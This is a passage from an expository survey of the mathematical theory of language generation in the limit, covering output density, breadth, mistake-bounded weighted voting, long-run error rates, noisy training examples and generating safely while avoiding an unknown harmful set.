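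$$\text{lower density} = \liminf_{N\to\infty} \frac{|O \cap K_N|}{N}, \qquad \text{upper density} = \limsup_{N\to\infty} \frac{|O \cap K_N|}{N}.$$

If the fraction keeps swinging between 10% and 90%, the lower density is 10% and the upper density is 90%. A guarantee on lower density is therefore stronger than the same guarantee on upper density.

The output of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can have density zero. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which $L_i$ contains the numbers 1 to $i$ and every number from $2^i$ upward. The target is $L_1 = \mathbb{N}$. If the adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on, the algorithm outputs 2, 4, 8 and so on, covering only 10 of the first 1,024 numbers.

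No deterministic learner can guarantee a density above 1/2, even if it knows the target. The adversary can keep listing the smallest string that neither side has produced, and the learner may not reuse it, so the learner gets at most every second string. A learner that outputs only even numbers does worse when the target is $\mathbb{N}$, because the adversary can list every second even number and only occasionally list odd ones, leaving the learner with a density of 1/4.

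Kleinberg and Wei first achieved a lower density of 1/8 for every countable collection, and later reached the optimal 1/2. Cai and colleagues also achieve 1/2, with a small change to the original algorithm. The original generates from the last critical language and adds one more candidate at every step. Their version waits to add a candidate until its current guess has stayed the same for $2^\tau$ steps, where $\tau$ increases by one each time the guess changes. It always outputs the smallest unused number in its guess. If an example contradicts the guess, the algorithm returns to the last critical language before it that still fits.

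Once the outputs are valid, we can compare the learner's share with the adversary's. Whenever the adversary is first to produce a number inside the learner's current guess, that number is larger than the learner's previous output, so the two form a pair. A number outside the guess has no such partner, but before the adversary produces each one, the learner has spent $2^\tau$ steps producing smaller numbers, with a different $\tau$ each time. The first $n$ numbers therefore include at most $\log_2 n$ such numbers, or 19 in the first million, and the learner's share tends to at least half.

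### A changing model and a fixed one

In the impossibility proof, the model can output only even numbers at infinitely many steps. This is compatible with the density result because density counts outputs over the whole run. When the target is $\mathbb{N}$, Cai and colleagues' learner can alternate between guessing $\mathbb{N}$ and some $E_n$, and it outputs missing odd numbers whenever its guess is $\mathbb{N}$.

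Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, compare this measure to what a user sees as the model keeps changing. A second measure is the density of everything the model could produce if training stopped at a given step. No learner can keep this density above a positive level for all countable collections. A counterexample is the running family with the powers of two in place of the even numbers and all other numbers in place of the odd numbers. The same adversary repeatedly forces the model back to powers of two, which have density zero in $\mathbb{N}$.

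Kleinberg and Wei prove that a learner can still guess the target exactly at infinitely many steps. For some collections, its guesses must therefore alternate forever between covering all of the target and covering almost none of it. A developer who stops training and releases the model cannot know at which kind of step training stopped.

### How the rules affect the limit

The limit of one half depends on the assumptions. Cai and colleagues show that a randomised learner can reach $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, if the adversary fixes the order of examples in advance. A learner that produces $q$ outputs per example can reach $q/(q+1)$, or about 91% for ten outputs.

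Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, remove the limit by allowing any fixed share of outputs to repeat earlier examples. If one output in a hundred may be a repeat, the learner can eventually copy every string the adversary shows. It therefore covers the whole target language, while the fraction of invalid outputs tends to zero.

Copying is less useful if the adversary withholds part of the target. Kleinberg and Wei proved in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) that if the adversary reveals only a subset with lower density $\alpha$, a learner can still guarantee density $\alpha/2$, and that this is optimal. If the adversary reveals a tenth of the target, the guarantee is 5%.

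Strauss and colleagues raise this to 90% by allowing errors to continue forever at a rate that tends to zero. One way is to output the first unused string, valid or not, at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and to generate safely at all other steps. Every string the adversary withholds then eventually appears. Panigrahi and colleagues show that, for each combination of density and error rate, there is a collection for which neither can be improved without worsening the other.

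Invalid training examples harm density more than validity. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that generation without a density requirement is still possible for all countable collections if the fraction of invalid examples tends to zero. But no learner can also guarantee positive density for all of them if invalid examples keep arriving forever, however rarely. The guarantee is possible again if the examples arrive in roughly the canonical order, with simple strings before complex ones.

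### Groups and gaps

A learner's outputs can have high density and still underrepresent a particular kind of string. Peale, Raman and Reingold address this with representative generation. As Kalavasis and colleagues describe it, representative generation requires the outputs to represent chosen groups of strings in proportion.

Suppose the groups are the even and odd numbers, and the learner must match each group's share of the distinct examples to within one percentage point. In the running family, it can match the odd numbers' share while that share is at least 1%, and output only even numbers otherwise. If the target is $E_3$, the odd share falls below 1% after 300 distinct examples and the errors stop. If the target is $\mathbb{N}$, every number is valid, so the learner makes no errors. Proportional representation is therefore compatible with validity here, although the learner could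 achieve it with a very narrow selection of odd numbers.

Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, look for gaps anywhere in the language. Their measure, lower Banach density, is the smallest fraction of any stretch of the ordering that the learner covers, in the limit of ever longer stretches. Suppose a learner covers every positive integer except those from $2^k$ to $2^k + k$, for each $k$. It misses only about 200 of the first million numbers, so its ordinary density is 1. But the gaps grow without limit, so its Banach density is 0.

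For some countable collections, every learner that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large stretches of the target language with almost no coverage. These collections have infinitely deep nesting of limits, where languages are limits of other languages that are themselves limits. Kleinberg and Wei show that a learner can achieve a Banach density of 1/2 whenever the nesting has finite depth. The running family meets this condition because $\mathbb{N}$ is the limit of the growing languages $E_n$, but no $E_n$ is the limit of other languages in the family.

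Later in the year, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) determined the best possible value for every target and showed that it can be any number from 0 to 1/2. A single learner can achieve the best value for all targets.

This changes if the strings are points in a space of two or more dimensions, which is closer to how language models represent text. Similar texts then lie near each other, so a gap may correspond to a neglected topic or style. In this setting, optimizing for one target can worsen results on another, so the designer has to decide which targets matter most.

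### Must a model hallucinate or collapse?

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a language model must either hallucinate or suffer mode collapse under exact breadth, approximate breadth and the two related definitions, but only for collections that fail the corresponding condition. Common summaries of this research omit that restriction. The claim is false for identifiable collections, which include every finite one. For example, all grammars that fit in a gigabyte form a finite collection, so exact breadth is possible for them in the limit, although, as with identification, no fixed number of examples is always enough.

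The summary is also false if breadth means that the outputs over the whole run have positive density, because for every countable collection a learner can achieve density 1/2 and eventually stop making errors. If breadth means leaving no large gaps, whether a learner can achieve it and eventually stop making errors depends on the collection. Both are possible for the running family, even though it is not identifiable.

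"Collapse" can also be a misleading word for what the theorems prove. In the collection of languages that omit at most one number, a learner that avoids errors may have to leave out a single valid string. A user would never notice that omission, which has little in common with a chatbot giving everyone the same few answers.

### What negative examples change

If the learner also sees negative examples, exact breadth is possible for every countable collection. Gold's learner names the first language on the list that is consistent with every label so far. Each wrong language ahead of the target differs from it on some string, and is ruled out when that string's label appears. Once the learner has reached the target, it can generate all the remaining valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with $n$ random labelled examples, the probability of failure falls at the rate $e^{-n}$. They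 see this as evidence that human feedback after pretraining can reduce hallucinations without causing mode collapse.

Their result assumes that the labels are correct and that every string, valid or invalid, has a positive probability of appearing. Even then, progress can be slow. Suppose the target is $E_3$, the learner's list begins with $\mathbb{N}$, and each labelled example has a one-in-a-million chance of being an invalid odd number. After half a million examples, there is a 61% chance that no invalid odd number has appeared, so the learner still treats every odd number as valid.

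Real feedback covers only a small part of what a model can output. If human raters label only numbers below 1,000, their labels cannot distinguish $E_{500}$ from any larger $E_n$ or from $\mathbb{N}$, because all contain every number in that range. Above 1,000, the learner has only positive examples, and the adversary can use the same strategy as before.

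## Counting errors instead of waiting for the last one

When a learner makes its last error can depend mainly on how long the adversary delays. Take again the two languages that share the numbers 1 to 100 and then continue with only even or only odd numbers. At each step, the learner outputs a number before the adversary shows a new example. Suppose the adversary shows the 100 shared numbers first. The learner can avoid errors by outputting unseen shared numbers while any remain. At step 101 it has to guess between even and odd, and the adversary shows a number of the other kind. The guess was therefore an error, but the new example identifies the target, so the learner never errs again.

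A careless learner might output even numbers above 100 from the start. If the target is the language with the odd numbers, it makes 101 errors, although both learners make their last error at step 101. Kleinberg and colleagues use pairs like this to show that a learner may need to make only one error, however late that error comes. In the extreme case of the two 20-symbol languages described earlier, the last error may come after all the shared strings have appeared, but it is also the only one.

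### A weighted vote

For a collection of $N$ languages, Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm that makes at most $\log_2 N$ errors. Every language starts with a weight of 1. At each step, the learner

1. adds up, for each unseen string, the weights of the languages that contain it, and outputs a string with the highest total,
2. looks at the adversary's example and sets the weight of every language that lacks it to 0, and
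3. doubles the weight of every remaining language that lacks the learner's own output.

The learner gets no feedback on whether its output was an error. But it can determine which languages would make the output an error, and it doubles their weights. The weight of a language that still fits the examples therefore records how many errors the learner has made if that language is the target.

For example, take four languages $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. The string $p$ belongs to $A$ and $B$, the string $q$ belongs to $C$ and $D$, and each language also has infinitely many strings of its own. The target is $D$.

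| Step | Output | Example | New weights of $A, B, C, D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p$ (error) | $q$ | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| 2 | a string found only in $C$ (error) | a string found only in $D$ | 0, 0, 0, 4 |

From step 3 onward, only $D$ has any weight, so every output is valid.

The proof of the bound rests on the fact that the total weight never grows. Let $W$ be the total before a step, $a$ the weight of the languages that contain the output, and $b$ the weight of those that contain the example. The learner could have output the example itself, since it was still unseen, so $a \geq b$. Setting weights to 0 leaves a total of $b$. The doubling then adds at most the weight of all languages that lack the output, which is $W - a$. The new total is therefore at most

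$$b + (W - a) \leq W.$$

The total weight starts at $N$ and never exceeds it. The target fits every example, so its weight never drops to 0 and instead doubles each time the learner makes an error. After $M$ errors, the target's weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the total, so $2^M \leq N$ and $M \leq \log_2 N$. With 1,000 candidates, the learner makes at most 9 errors, because $2^{10}$ is more than 1,000.

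The doubling is essential because, if all remaining languages had equal votes, an adversary could sometimes let each error rule out only one wrong language, which would allow up to 999 errors. Doubling gives more weight to languages in which the learner has already made many errors, so the target soon wins the vote.

No algorithm can guarantee a lower number for every collection of $N$ languages. The four-language example extends to 512 languages that the adversary can split in half nine times. At each split, the learner's output is valid in at most one half, and the adversary then shows a string from the other half. Some collections are much easier; for example, the first 1,000 languages of the running family all contain the even numbers, so the vote produces no errors. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open how to calculate the lowest possible number of errors for each collection.

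It also takes roughly $\log_2 N$ bits to specify one of the $N$ candidates, so if the candidates are all the grammars that fit in a gigabyte, the bound is about eight billion errors.

For finite collections, the vote also keeps the best possible guarantee on the time of the last error. An unseen string that belongs to every remaining language receives the full weight of the vote, so the learner always outputs such a string if one exists.

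### Finding the winning string

The bound ignores computing time, and the search for the string with the most votes can be very slow. *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Jimenez, Kozachinskiy and Opazo, 2026) studies strings of $n$ bits and rules such as "bit 4 is 1, or bit 9 is 0, or bit 17 is 1". With 100 bits, there are about 1.3 million rules with three conditions, so the vote makes at most 20 errors. A computer can easily update 1.3 million weights, but a direct search for the unseen string with the most votes might have to check up to $2^{100}$ strings.

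Under the strong RSA assumption, which is standard in cryptography, Jimenez and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time learner can keep the number of errors polynomial in $n$, let alone logarithmic.

Other rules are easier. Suppose a string is valid if it meets every condition in a list, such as "bit 4 is 1 and bit 9 is 0". The learner finds the positions at which all examples so far agree and outputs another string with the same bits there, which is always valid. The learner can err only after it has run out of such strings, and then the next example must differ at one of those positions. This can happen only about $n$ times.

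### Infinite lists

The languages in an infinite list cannot all start with the same weight, because the total would be infinite. Kleinberg and colleagues give the $i$-th language a starting weight of $1/i^2$, which makes the total $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. At step $t$, the learner considers only the first $2^t$ languages.

If the target is $L_i$, it joins the vote after at most $\log_2 i$ steps, so the learner makes at most $\log_2 i$ errors before then. Each later error doubles the target's weight, which can never exceed $\pi^2/6$. This allows at most $2\log_2 i + 0.72$ further errors, so

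$$\text{total errors} \leq 3\log_2 i + 0.72.$$

After rounding, this means at most 29 errors for the 1,000th language on the list and 59 for the millionth. The learner doesn't know the target's position, so no single number holds for the whole list. But a developer who thinks some candidates are more likely can put them first.

### Fewer errors, but later ones

Charikar and Pabbaraju's algorithm for infinite lists instead bounds when the last error occurs. Let $m_i$ be the size of the largest finite overlap between $L_i$ and any group of earlier languages on the list. If the target is $L_i$, the algorithm stops making errors after roughly $\max(i, m_i)$ distinct examples, in any order. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always combine this guarantee with a logarithmic number of errors.

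Their proof arranges the strings in rows:

- $L_1$ contains all of row 1.
- $L_2$ contains the first 10 strings of row 1 and all of row 2.
- $L_3$ contains the first 10 strings of row 1, the first 100 of row 2 and all of row 3.

The adversary shows the 10 strings from row 1, then the 100 from row 2, and continues with ten times as many strings from each later row.

After the first 10 examples, no unseen string of $L_1$ belongs to any other language, so the learner must choose between generating a string from $L_1$ and generating one from the other languages. It must choose $L_1$, because $L_1$ has no earlier languages to overlap with and the guarantee therefore requires errors to stop almost immediately if $L_1$ is the target. After 110 examples, the learner faces the same choice between $L_2$ and all later languages. It must choose $L_2$, because $L_2$ shares only 10 strings with $L_1$,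 and if $L_2$ is the target, an error at step 111 would come about eleven times later than the guarantee allows. If the target is $L_i$, the learner makes $i-1$ errors this way. Replacing the factor of ten with a larger one extends the proof to guarantees that are weaker by any constant factor.

For the 1,000th language, this means at least 999 errors, compared with at most 29 for the weighted vote. The vote avoids most of them by switching its guesses to later languages, but it may then make late errors on the earlier ones. Kleinberg and colleagues also modify Charikar and Pabbaraju's algorithm so that it makes at most $2(i-1)$ errors and keeps its guarantee about when errors stop. The vote is preferable if every error does harm, but that guarantee may be more useful if errors during training are harmless.

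### Errors that never stop

For some uncountable collections, no learner can guarantee a finite number of errors. Panigrahi and colleagues ask what fraction of outputs must then be wrong. Let $W_t$ be the number of errors in the first $t$ steps. A learner generates at error rate $\beta$ if, for every target language and every order of examples,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \frac{W_t}{t} \leq \beta.$$

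The fraction may exceed $\beta$, but the excess must shrink to zero over time. In this version of the game, the learner sees an example before each output. The adversary must show a new string every time, because it could otherwise raise the error rate by repeating old ones.

Panigrahi and colleagues' example of rate 0 uses an infinite tree in which every node has two children. A node at depth $d$ holds $d$ strings, and each language consists of all the strings along one infinite path from the root. Once one string from a node has appeared, the node's other strings must also be valid, so the learner outputs one of those. It can err only when the adversary has just shown a node's last string. To show every string at $m$ nodes, the adversary needs at least $1 + 2 + \dots + m$ steps. It can therefore cause at most 1,413 errors in the first million steps, or 0.14%, and this fraction tends to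 zero as the number of steps grows.

But the adversary can force any learner to keep making errors forever. Each time the adversary finishes a node, the learner's next output can be valid on at most one of the two branches below, so the adversary takes a branch where that output is invalid.

Panigrahi and colleagues also construct, for every rate $\beta$ above 0, a collection that allows generation at rate $\beta$ but at no lower rate. For a rate of 50%, each node can hold 6 guaranteed strings, which belong to every language whose path passes through the node, and 20 optional ones, of which each such language contains exactly 4. The adversary shows the guaranteed strings first. After each of the first five, the learner can output another guaranteed string. After the sixth, and after each of the 4 optional strings that follow, it has to guess. If it guesses an optional string, the adversary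 leaves that string out of the target language. If it guesses a string further down the tree, the adversary avoids that branch, which is always possible because every node has 11 children. The learner therefore errs after 5 of the 10 examples from each node.

The earlier example of all infinite sets of positive integers is at the top of this hierarchy, and no learner can guarantee even one valid output for it.

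All of these collections are uncountable. For countable collections, which include every collection of grammars or programs, a long-run error rate of 0 is always possible. The hierarchy therefore gives no reason to think that a real model must have an error rate of, say, 5%.

### When occasional errors are worth making

Even for countable collections, a learner may do better if it never stops making errors. Strauss and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between precision and recall. Precision is the long-run fraction of the learner's distinct outputs that are valid, and recall is the fraction of the target language that the learner covers. A third measure, tail precision, depends only on the newest outputs. If a learner's errors become ever rarer but never stop, its precision can tend to 1 while its tail precision is 0.

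As described earlier, errors of this kind help when the adversary withholds much of the target, because the learner can occasionally try an unused string instead of generating safely. If the adversary reveals a fraction $a$ of the language, Strauss and colleagues' learner changes the guaranteed recall from $a/2$ to

$$\max\left(1-a,\ \frac{a}{3}\right).$$

The first term comes from the withheld strings, all of which the learner eventually tries. The second term comes from the learner's safe outputs. The adversary can show two strings between one safe output and the next, so the learner may get only one string in three.

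The new guarantee is better only if the adversary reveals less than two thirds of the language. If the adversary reveals 80%, the new guarantee is 27%, compared with 40% for a learner that eventually stops erring. If it reveals everything, allowing errors to continue cannot raise the guarantee above one half.

Allowing errors can help a learner meet deadlines even if the adversary reveals the whole target. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) rank strings by preference and count the string of rank $i$ as covered only if the learner produces it by step $D(i)$. They prove that for some countable collections, no learner that eventually stops making errors can guarantee covering any positive fraction of the target in time, however late the deadlines are.

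The powers-of-two version of the running family is one example. The adversary can show only powers of two until the deadlines for the first million numbers have passed. The target might contain nothing else, so a learner that avoids errors will have produced almost none of the other numbers. But if the target is $\mathbb{N}$, the learner has missed the deadlines for almost all of the first million numbers, since only 20 of them are powers of two. The adversary can repeat this on ever larger scales.

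A learner that keeps guessing other numbers can cover half the target in time if $D(i)$ grows faster than linearly. Its error rate can still tend to zero, but Ganju and colleagues show that it can fall only so quickly. If $D(i) = i^2$, no such learner can guarantee that its number of errors by step $t$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{t}$, which is 1,000 at step one million. Requiring timely coverage therefore makes infinitely many errors unavoidable even for some countable collections.

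### Bad training examples

In the weighted vote, a single invalid example can permanently set the target's weight to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prevent this with gentler updates. One version multiplies a language's weight by 1.5 if the language lacks the learner's output, and halves it if the language lacks the example. With $B$ invalid examples, the learner makes at most $2(B + \log_2 N)$ errors. For 1,000 candidates and 50 invalid examples, the bound is 119 errors, up from 9 with no invalid examples. The learner doesn't need to know which examples are invalid.

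Guarantees on the number of examples needed can be more fragile. In *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, Li and Zhang (2026) divide the strings into infinitely many columns and let each language consist of one or more whole columns. With clean data, a single example shows that its entire column is valid. If one example may be invalid, the adversary can show one string from each of many columns, and any of those columns might be the wrong one. Li and Zhang prove that no learner can then guarantee that it will stop erring after a fixed number of examples, even one that depends on the target language. This collection of languages is uncountable. For countable collections, Li and Zhang credit Raman and Raman with proving that such a guarantee still holds with any finite number of invalid examples, although the learner may need more data.

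For any countable collection of languages, a learner can cope with infinitely many invalid examples if their share of the data tends to zero. Mehrotra and colleagues achieve this by ranking the candidate languages and lowering a language's rank whenever too many examples fall outside it. The target language loses rank only finitely often, while languages that fit the data badly keep losing rank.

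If the share of invalid examples stays above zero, some finite collections no longer allow this. Suppose there are 11 languages, each containing all positive integers except those with a different remainder on division by 11. The adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whichever language is the target, one example in 11 is invalid. Every output is also invalid in exactly one of the 11 languages. The learner receives the same examples in all 11 cases, so its error rates across them add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them is 1/11 (about 9%) or more, however much data of this kind it receives.

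Kleinberg and colleagues' noise-tolerant vote can come arbitrarily close to this limit if its updates are small enough. One reliable negative example would remove the limit, because a number known to be invalid identifies the target.

### Steps are not queries

In this theory, an error rate of 1% means that the learner errs on 1% of the steps in one endless game, with examples in the worst possible order. The theory assumes no probability distribution over prompts, so the rate isn't a user's chance of getting a wrong answer. The learner also receives a new example at every step, while a released model may receive none. If a developer stops training just before the learner's only error, the released model may give the same invalid output to every user, whereas a learner that continued would err only once.

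The learner is also allowed to repeat an output until the adversary shows it. If it outputs the same valid string 99 times and then a new invalid one, its error rate over those steps is 1%, but half of its distinct outputs are invalid. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also prove their hierarchy for learners that are not allowed to repeat an output.

A learner with a low long-run error rate can also make many errors in a row. Suppose a learner errs only in streaks that begin at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, each lasting for 0.9% of the steps taken so far, rounded down. Its long-run error rate is below 1%, but it makes about nine million consecutive errors starting at step one billion.

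## Avoiding a harmful set inside the language

In the results so far, an output is undesired only if it lies outside the target language, but harmful content is often part of that language. For example, working instructions for making a poison are accurate, fluent text, and a model's web training data may well include some. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, model this situation with two unknown languages instead of one.

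The adversary picks a target $K$ from one candidate collection and a harmful language $H$ from another. Both collections are countable, all their languages are infinite, and $K$ and $H$ may overlap. At each step, the adversary shows either a string from $K$ labeled "valid" or a string from $H$ labeled "harmful". Every string of $K$ must eventually appear as valid and every string of $H$ as harmful, so a string in both languages appears with both labels. The learner gets no feedback on its own outputs. From some step onward, each output must be an unseen string of the safe language $K \setminus H$.

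If the safe language is finite, the adversary can use up all its strings. The learner must then output only $\bot$, a special symbol for silence, from some step onward.

### A valid string may turn out to be harmful

Suppose $K$ contains all positive integers and $H$ contains the multiples of 10. The number 20 will appear as valid at one step and as harmful at another, in either order. A number labeled "harmful" is therefore certainly in $H$, but one labeled only "valid" so far may also be in $H$.

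This breaks Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, which relies on no example ever contradicting the target. If its candidates are the possible safe languages and 20 appears as valid first, 20 seems to contradict the true safe language, which lacks it, and the algorithm discards the right answer. The algorithm could restore that answer once 20 appears as harmful, but by then the adversary may have shown 30 as valid. If the adversary always shows the next such number as valid before showing the previous one as harmful, the true safe language never fits the examples.

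Ignoring the harmful labels doesn't work either. The algorithm would eventually produce only strings of $K$, but an adversary could make it output one multiple of 10 after another by holding back 10, then 20, then 30.

### Naming the safe language

In their first theorem, Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that no learner can achieve safe identification for every pair of collections. Safe identification requires the learner to eventually name $K \setminus H$ and keep to that answer.

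In their example, $K$ contains all integers. $H$ contains the nonnegative even numbers and either the first $n$ negative integers or all of them. The adversary lists every integer as valid and the nonnegative even numbers as harmful until the learner names the safe language for $n = 0$. The adversary then lists $-1$ as harmful and waits for the learner to name the safe language for $n = 1$, and so on. This is Gold's strategy applied to $H$. If the learner keeps naming the expected language at each step, the adversary eventually lists every negative integer as harmful, so all those answers were wrong.

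The result may seem surprising, because harmful strings act as negative examples for the safe language, and negative examples usually make identification possible. In the example Anastasopoulos and colleagues give, every unsafe integer eventually appears as harmful, but the learner still fails because it never gets confirmation that a string is safe. They attribute the result to missing negative examples, since a string outside both $K$ and $H$ never appears, but their example has no such strings.

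Safe generation is easy in this example. The learner can output positive odd numbers forever, because they belong to every candidate for $K$ and to no candidate for $H$. An impossibility result for safe generation therefore requires a separate proof.

### The reduction from identification

The second theorem states that safe generation is at least as hard as ordinary identification. Its proof is a reduction. Anastasopoulos and colleagues assume that some algorithm can generate safely for all pairs of collections, and use it to build a learner that identifies the target in any single collection. Since Gold showed that no such learner exists, the safe generator could not exist either. At step $t$, the learner they build

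1. takes the first $t$ candidates and drops those that the examples contradict,
2. compares the remaining candidates in pairs, and
3. sorts them so that smaller languages come before languages that contain them, and names the first.

The learner can use the safe generator to test whether $M$ is a subset of $N$ by running it with $M$ as the target language and $N$ as the harmful language. If $M$ is a subset of $N$, no output can be in $M$ but not in $N$. Otherwise, the generator should eventually output such a string, which the learner can confirm by checking whether the string belongs to each language.

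The target should end up first in the sorted list, because any candidate that lacks one of its strings is eventually eliminated and any candidate that contains the whole target comes after it. According to the proof, the learner is right from the last of these eliminations onward.

This last step fails in the January 2026 version, because infinitely many candidates may have to drop out and there may be no time by which all of them have done so. Take the running family in the order $\mathbb{N}, E_0, E_1, E_2, \dots$, let the target be $\mathbb{N}$, and let the adversary show $1, 2, 3, \dots$. Every $E_n$ drops out eventually, but from step 4 onward the first $t$ candidates always include some larger $E_n$ that still fits. That $E_n$ is a subset of $\mathbb{N}$, so it comes earlier in the sorted list, and the learner never names $\mathbb{N}$ again. All the comparisons in this run are correct,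 so a better safe generator would not help. The proof also assumes a single time after which the safe generator is right about every pair of candidates, but with infinitely many pairs there may be no such time.

The problem is more general than one badly chosen maximum. The comparisons only show which candidates contain which, and a learner with unlimited computing power already knows this because it knows the collection. Gold's theorem still applies to that learner, because the examples do not contain enough information. A safe generator that only compares known candidates cannot supply the missing information.

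Gaps in proofs are not unusual in this young field, and the theorems often still hold. In *GenLimitLib*, Li and Zhang (2026) describe a library of computer-checked proofs that covers 30 papers about generation in the limit. They found a gap in one of Charikar and Pabbaraju's proofs and closed it without changing the theorem or the algorithm. Of the 405 claims in the library, they list 14 as inconsistent or contradicted as stated, and 5 more as having an incomplete proof or an unclear statement.

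### Impossibility without the reduction

Anastasopoulos and colleagues give a second impossibility proof that does not use the reduction. It applies even to learners that can query whether one language contains another. A simplified version uses the running family. Suppose $K$ is $\mathbb{N}$, which the learner knows, and $H$ is either some $E_n$ or $\mathbb{N}$. If $H$ is $E_n$, infinitely many odd numbers are safe and the learner must output those. If $H$ is $\mathbb{N}$, nothing is safe and the learner must fall silent. Whenever the learner outputs an odd number that still seems safe, the adversary shows the next odd number as harmful. In the limit $H$ is $\mathbb{N}$, and the learner has produced outputs infinitely often when it should have fallen silent.

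This argument depends on requiring the learner to output nothing once nothing safe remains. If any output were allowed in that case, the learner would succeed for every $E_n$ by choosing unseen odd numbers larger than any odd number labelled harmful.

The following argument, which is not in the paper, works even though infinitely many safe strings always exist. Divide the positive integers by their remainder on division by 3:

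$$A = \{3, 6, 9, \dots\},\quad B = \{1, 4, 7, \dots\},\quad C = \{2, 5, 8, \dots\}.$$

For each $n$, let $K_n$ be $B$ plus the first $n$ elements of $C$, and let $H_n$ be $A$ plus the first $n$ elements of $B$. The collections also contain the unions of these sequences, $K_\infty = B \cup C$ and $H_\infty = A \cup B$. The adversary uses only matching pairs, which we call worlds.

| World | Valid strings | Harmful strings | Safe strings |
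|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $B$ | $A$ | 1, 4, 7, 10, … |
| 2 | $B$, 2, 5 | $A$, 1, 4 | 2, 5, 7, 10, 13, … |
| $\infty$ | $B$ and $C$ | $A$ and $B$ | 2, 5, 8, 11, … |

The adversary begins as if the world were 0. In stage $n$, it

1. shows the first $n$ elements of $C$ as valid and the first $n$ elements of $B$ as harmful,
2. continues to list the strings of $K_n$ and $H_n$ with their labels, always including at least one new string from each of $A$ and $B$, and
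3. moves to stage $n+1$ as soon as the learner outputs an element of $B$.

Suppose some stage $n$ never ends. Then the world is $n$, and once the first $n$ elements of $C$ have appeared, the only unseen safe strings are in $B$. The learner never outputs one of those, so all its later outputs are wrong. Now suppose every stage ends. Then the world is $\infty$, where every element of $B$ is harmful, and the learner has output elements of $B$ infinitely often. Therefore, no learner can succeed in every world, even when the two languages are guaranteed to match.

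The learner could avoid harm completely by outputting only elements of $C$, which are not harmful in any world. But in world 2, every element of $C$ except 2 and 5 is invalid. The argument therefore shows only that the learner cannot avoid harmful and invalid outputs at the same time.

### From infinitely many errors to a rate

The theorems of Anastasopoulos and colleagues show only that a learner fails at infinitely many steps. They give no harm rate, because the failures could become ever rarer. In the example with remainders, however, a more patient adversary can force a high rate. This result is also not in the paper.

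Suppose the long-run error rate, as Panigrahi and colleagues define it, is at most 1% in each of the worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on. In stage $n$, once the first $n$ elements of $C$ have appeared, every correct output is an element of $B$. If the adversary waits long enough before moving to the next stage, close to 99% of all outputs so far will be elements of $B$. In world $\infty$ these outputs are all harmful, so the share of harmful outputs returns to about 99% in every stage.

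More generally, if the error rate is at most $\beta$ in all the finite worlds, it is at least $1 - \beta$ in world $\infty$. The lowest error rate a learner can guarantee in every world is therefore 50%, which it achieves by alternating between unseen elements of $B$ that have no harmful label and unseen elements of $C$. In ordinary generation, by contrast, a learner can achieve a long-run error rate of 0 for every countable collection.

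These percentages describe the worst world in a collection built to defeat the learner, so, like the earlier long-run rates, they are not forecasts for a real chatbot. The general theorem proves only that such collections exist. It does not establish whether the harmful content a particular developer wants to avoid behaves like $H_n$, whose boundary remains uncertain no matter how many examples the learner has seen.

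### Harmful sets that a learner can avoid

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also identify several cases in which safe generation is possible. In the simplest case, only finitely many strings of $K$ are harmful, even if $H$ is infinite. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm then works unchanged, because the adversary must eventually show all the harmful strings of $K$, and from then on every unseen string of $K$ is safe. The learner doesn't need the harmful labels. But this safety is weak, since the learner may produce any of those harmful strings before the adversary shows it.

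Safe generation is also possible if $K \setminus H$ is infinite for every candidate $K$ and every candidate $H$. As before, the learner guesses the last critical language for $K$, which is eventually the target or a subset of it. For $H$, it can guess the first candidate on the list that contains all the harmful examples seen so far. Once the examples have ruled out every earlier candidate that lacks some harmful string, this guess contains all of $H$. Any string in the first guess but not the second is then safe, and by assumption there are infinitely many such strings.

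For example, let $K$ be any language in the running family and let $H$ be the multiples of some number from 3 upward, listed in order. If $H$ is the multiples of 6, the learner's guess stays at the multiples of 3 forever. The learner avoids all harmful strings, but it also never outputs 9, which is harmless and may be valid.

The same method works when the developer can describe the harmful set exactly, as in Anastasopoulos and colleagues' example of all strings that contain the word "bomb". This requires only that every candidate target has infinitely many strings without that word. The method also works if the learner knows $K$ exactly and infinitely many strings of $K$ are safe whatever $H$ is. The example with remainders therefore needs uncertainty about both languages. It violates the condition on pairs because $K_2 \setminus H_\infty$ contains only 2 and 5. A cautious learner that combined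 these two guesses would run out of strings in world 2, even though 7, 10, 13 and infinitely many others are safe there. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude informally that the task is achievable when harm is defined narrowly but can become impossible when it is defined very broadly.

In the remaining case, both collections are identifiable and the learner can test whether one set contains another. The learner identifies $K$ and $H$, each from its own examples. At each step, it checks whether $K$ contains any string outside both $H$ and the examples so far. If so, it searches for one and outputs it; otherwise it outputs $\bot$.

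Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue from the halting problem that an ordinary program may be unable to answer that question. Let $K$ contain 0 and all positive integers, and let $H$ contain the positive integers, plus 0 if a given program stops. No algorithm can decide for every program whether $K \setminus H$ is empty. However, $K \setminus H$ contains at most the number 0, so the learner can correctly output $\bot$ without deciding whether the set is empty.

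A different example supports their conclusion. Let $H$ contain every even number, and each odd number $2t+1$ for which a given program prints nothing at step $t$. The learner must then keep producing strings if the program prints infinitely often, and eventually stop if it prints only finitely often. No algorithm can do this in the limit for every program, even if it can read the program's code.

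### Labels that settle whether a string is safe

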